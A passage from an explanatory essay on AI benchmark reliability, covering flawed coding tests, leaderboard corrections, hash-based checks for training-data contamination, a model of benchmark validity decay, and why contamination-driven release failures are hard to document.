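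Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program to find coding tests that require names or file paths the task description never mentions. About 89% of the problems it flagged were real, and it found about 93% of those that existed. On the benchmark SWE-Milestone, 25 of 98 graded stages had at least one such test. Removing the affected tests shifted some scores but left the agents' ranking largely unchanged. Liu's suggestions are even easier to carry out, such as reporting what share of an agent's attempts were graded. HAL's managers confirmed three errors within five weeks of Liu's report, which shows how quickly people can correct a leaderboard when its records are public.

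Leak checks are harder to make convincing. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a leaderboard where developers can submit a record of a training run for a trusted website to verify. The record contains hashes, which are short codes calculated from each piece of training data, and the website compares them with the hashes of known texts. This would be stronger evidence than a developer's word. But changing a single letter normally gives a text a different hash, so the comparison would miss the reworded questions that Spiesberger and colleagues found. The second score has a similar limit, because training on leaked questions can also raise scores on the clean ones.

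Openness can also damage a benchmark. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how a benchmark's validity, *B*, changes from one period to the next:

*B*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*B*ₜ + *A*,

where δ is the share of validity lost and *A* is what new work adds. Publishing the questions raises δ, because they end up in training data. Publishing the procedures raises *A*, because outsiders can hold the makers to account. Esposito and Zhang assume these effects and do not measure them, and some of their other evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators. Still, the distinction suggests a workable compromise, in which makers publish how they reviewed and protected the questions but keep the current ones secret. Outsiders would then have to trust the makers' account of individual tasks, unless an independent auditor could see them.

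Readers may also ignore warnings about the scores. *The Trust Paradox* describes researchers who knew about gaming and used leaderboards anyway, and companies promoted scores that carried footnotes about memorisation.

### No documented case of the whole chain

None of the cases examined so far shows a contaminated score leading to a release that failed because of the contamination. Soofi S had a leak, but its ranking stayed the same without the affected benchmark. Llama 4 disappointed users, but the misleading score came from a different version of the model. The first Epic sepsis model performed poorly in hospitals mainly because of how the company had defined and tested for sepsis.

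A case in which contamination changed a release decision would be hard to document, even if it had happened. Suppose a developer releases any model that scores at least 65%, and contamination adds 7 points. Contamination then changes the decision only if the model's clean score is between 58% and 65%. If candidate models' clean scores are spread evenly from 50% to 90%, about one in six falls in that range. To show that a particular released model did, an investigator would need to know the developer's threshold, which is usually private, and the model's clean score, which even the developer may not know.

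The investigator would then have to show why the model failed. A wrong answer to a user's question looks the same whether the developer overestimated the model because of a leak or because the test was too easy. The best evidence would be a second model trained without the leaked questions, and few developers would pay for one after a failure. Buyers have even less reason to investigate, because a company whose new model disappoints can switch to another without learning that contamination had affected its choice.

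The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence against the argument, though it is stronger evidence against large failures than against small ones. Testers noticed the discrepancy in Llama 4 almost immediately, and they would probably also have noticed a similar one caused by leaked questions in another well-known model. A model whose score was 4 points too high could disappoint thousands of users without anyone tracing the cause.
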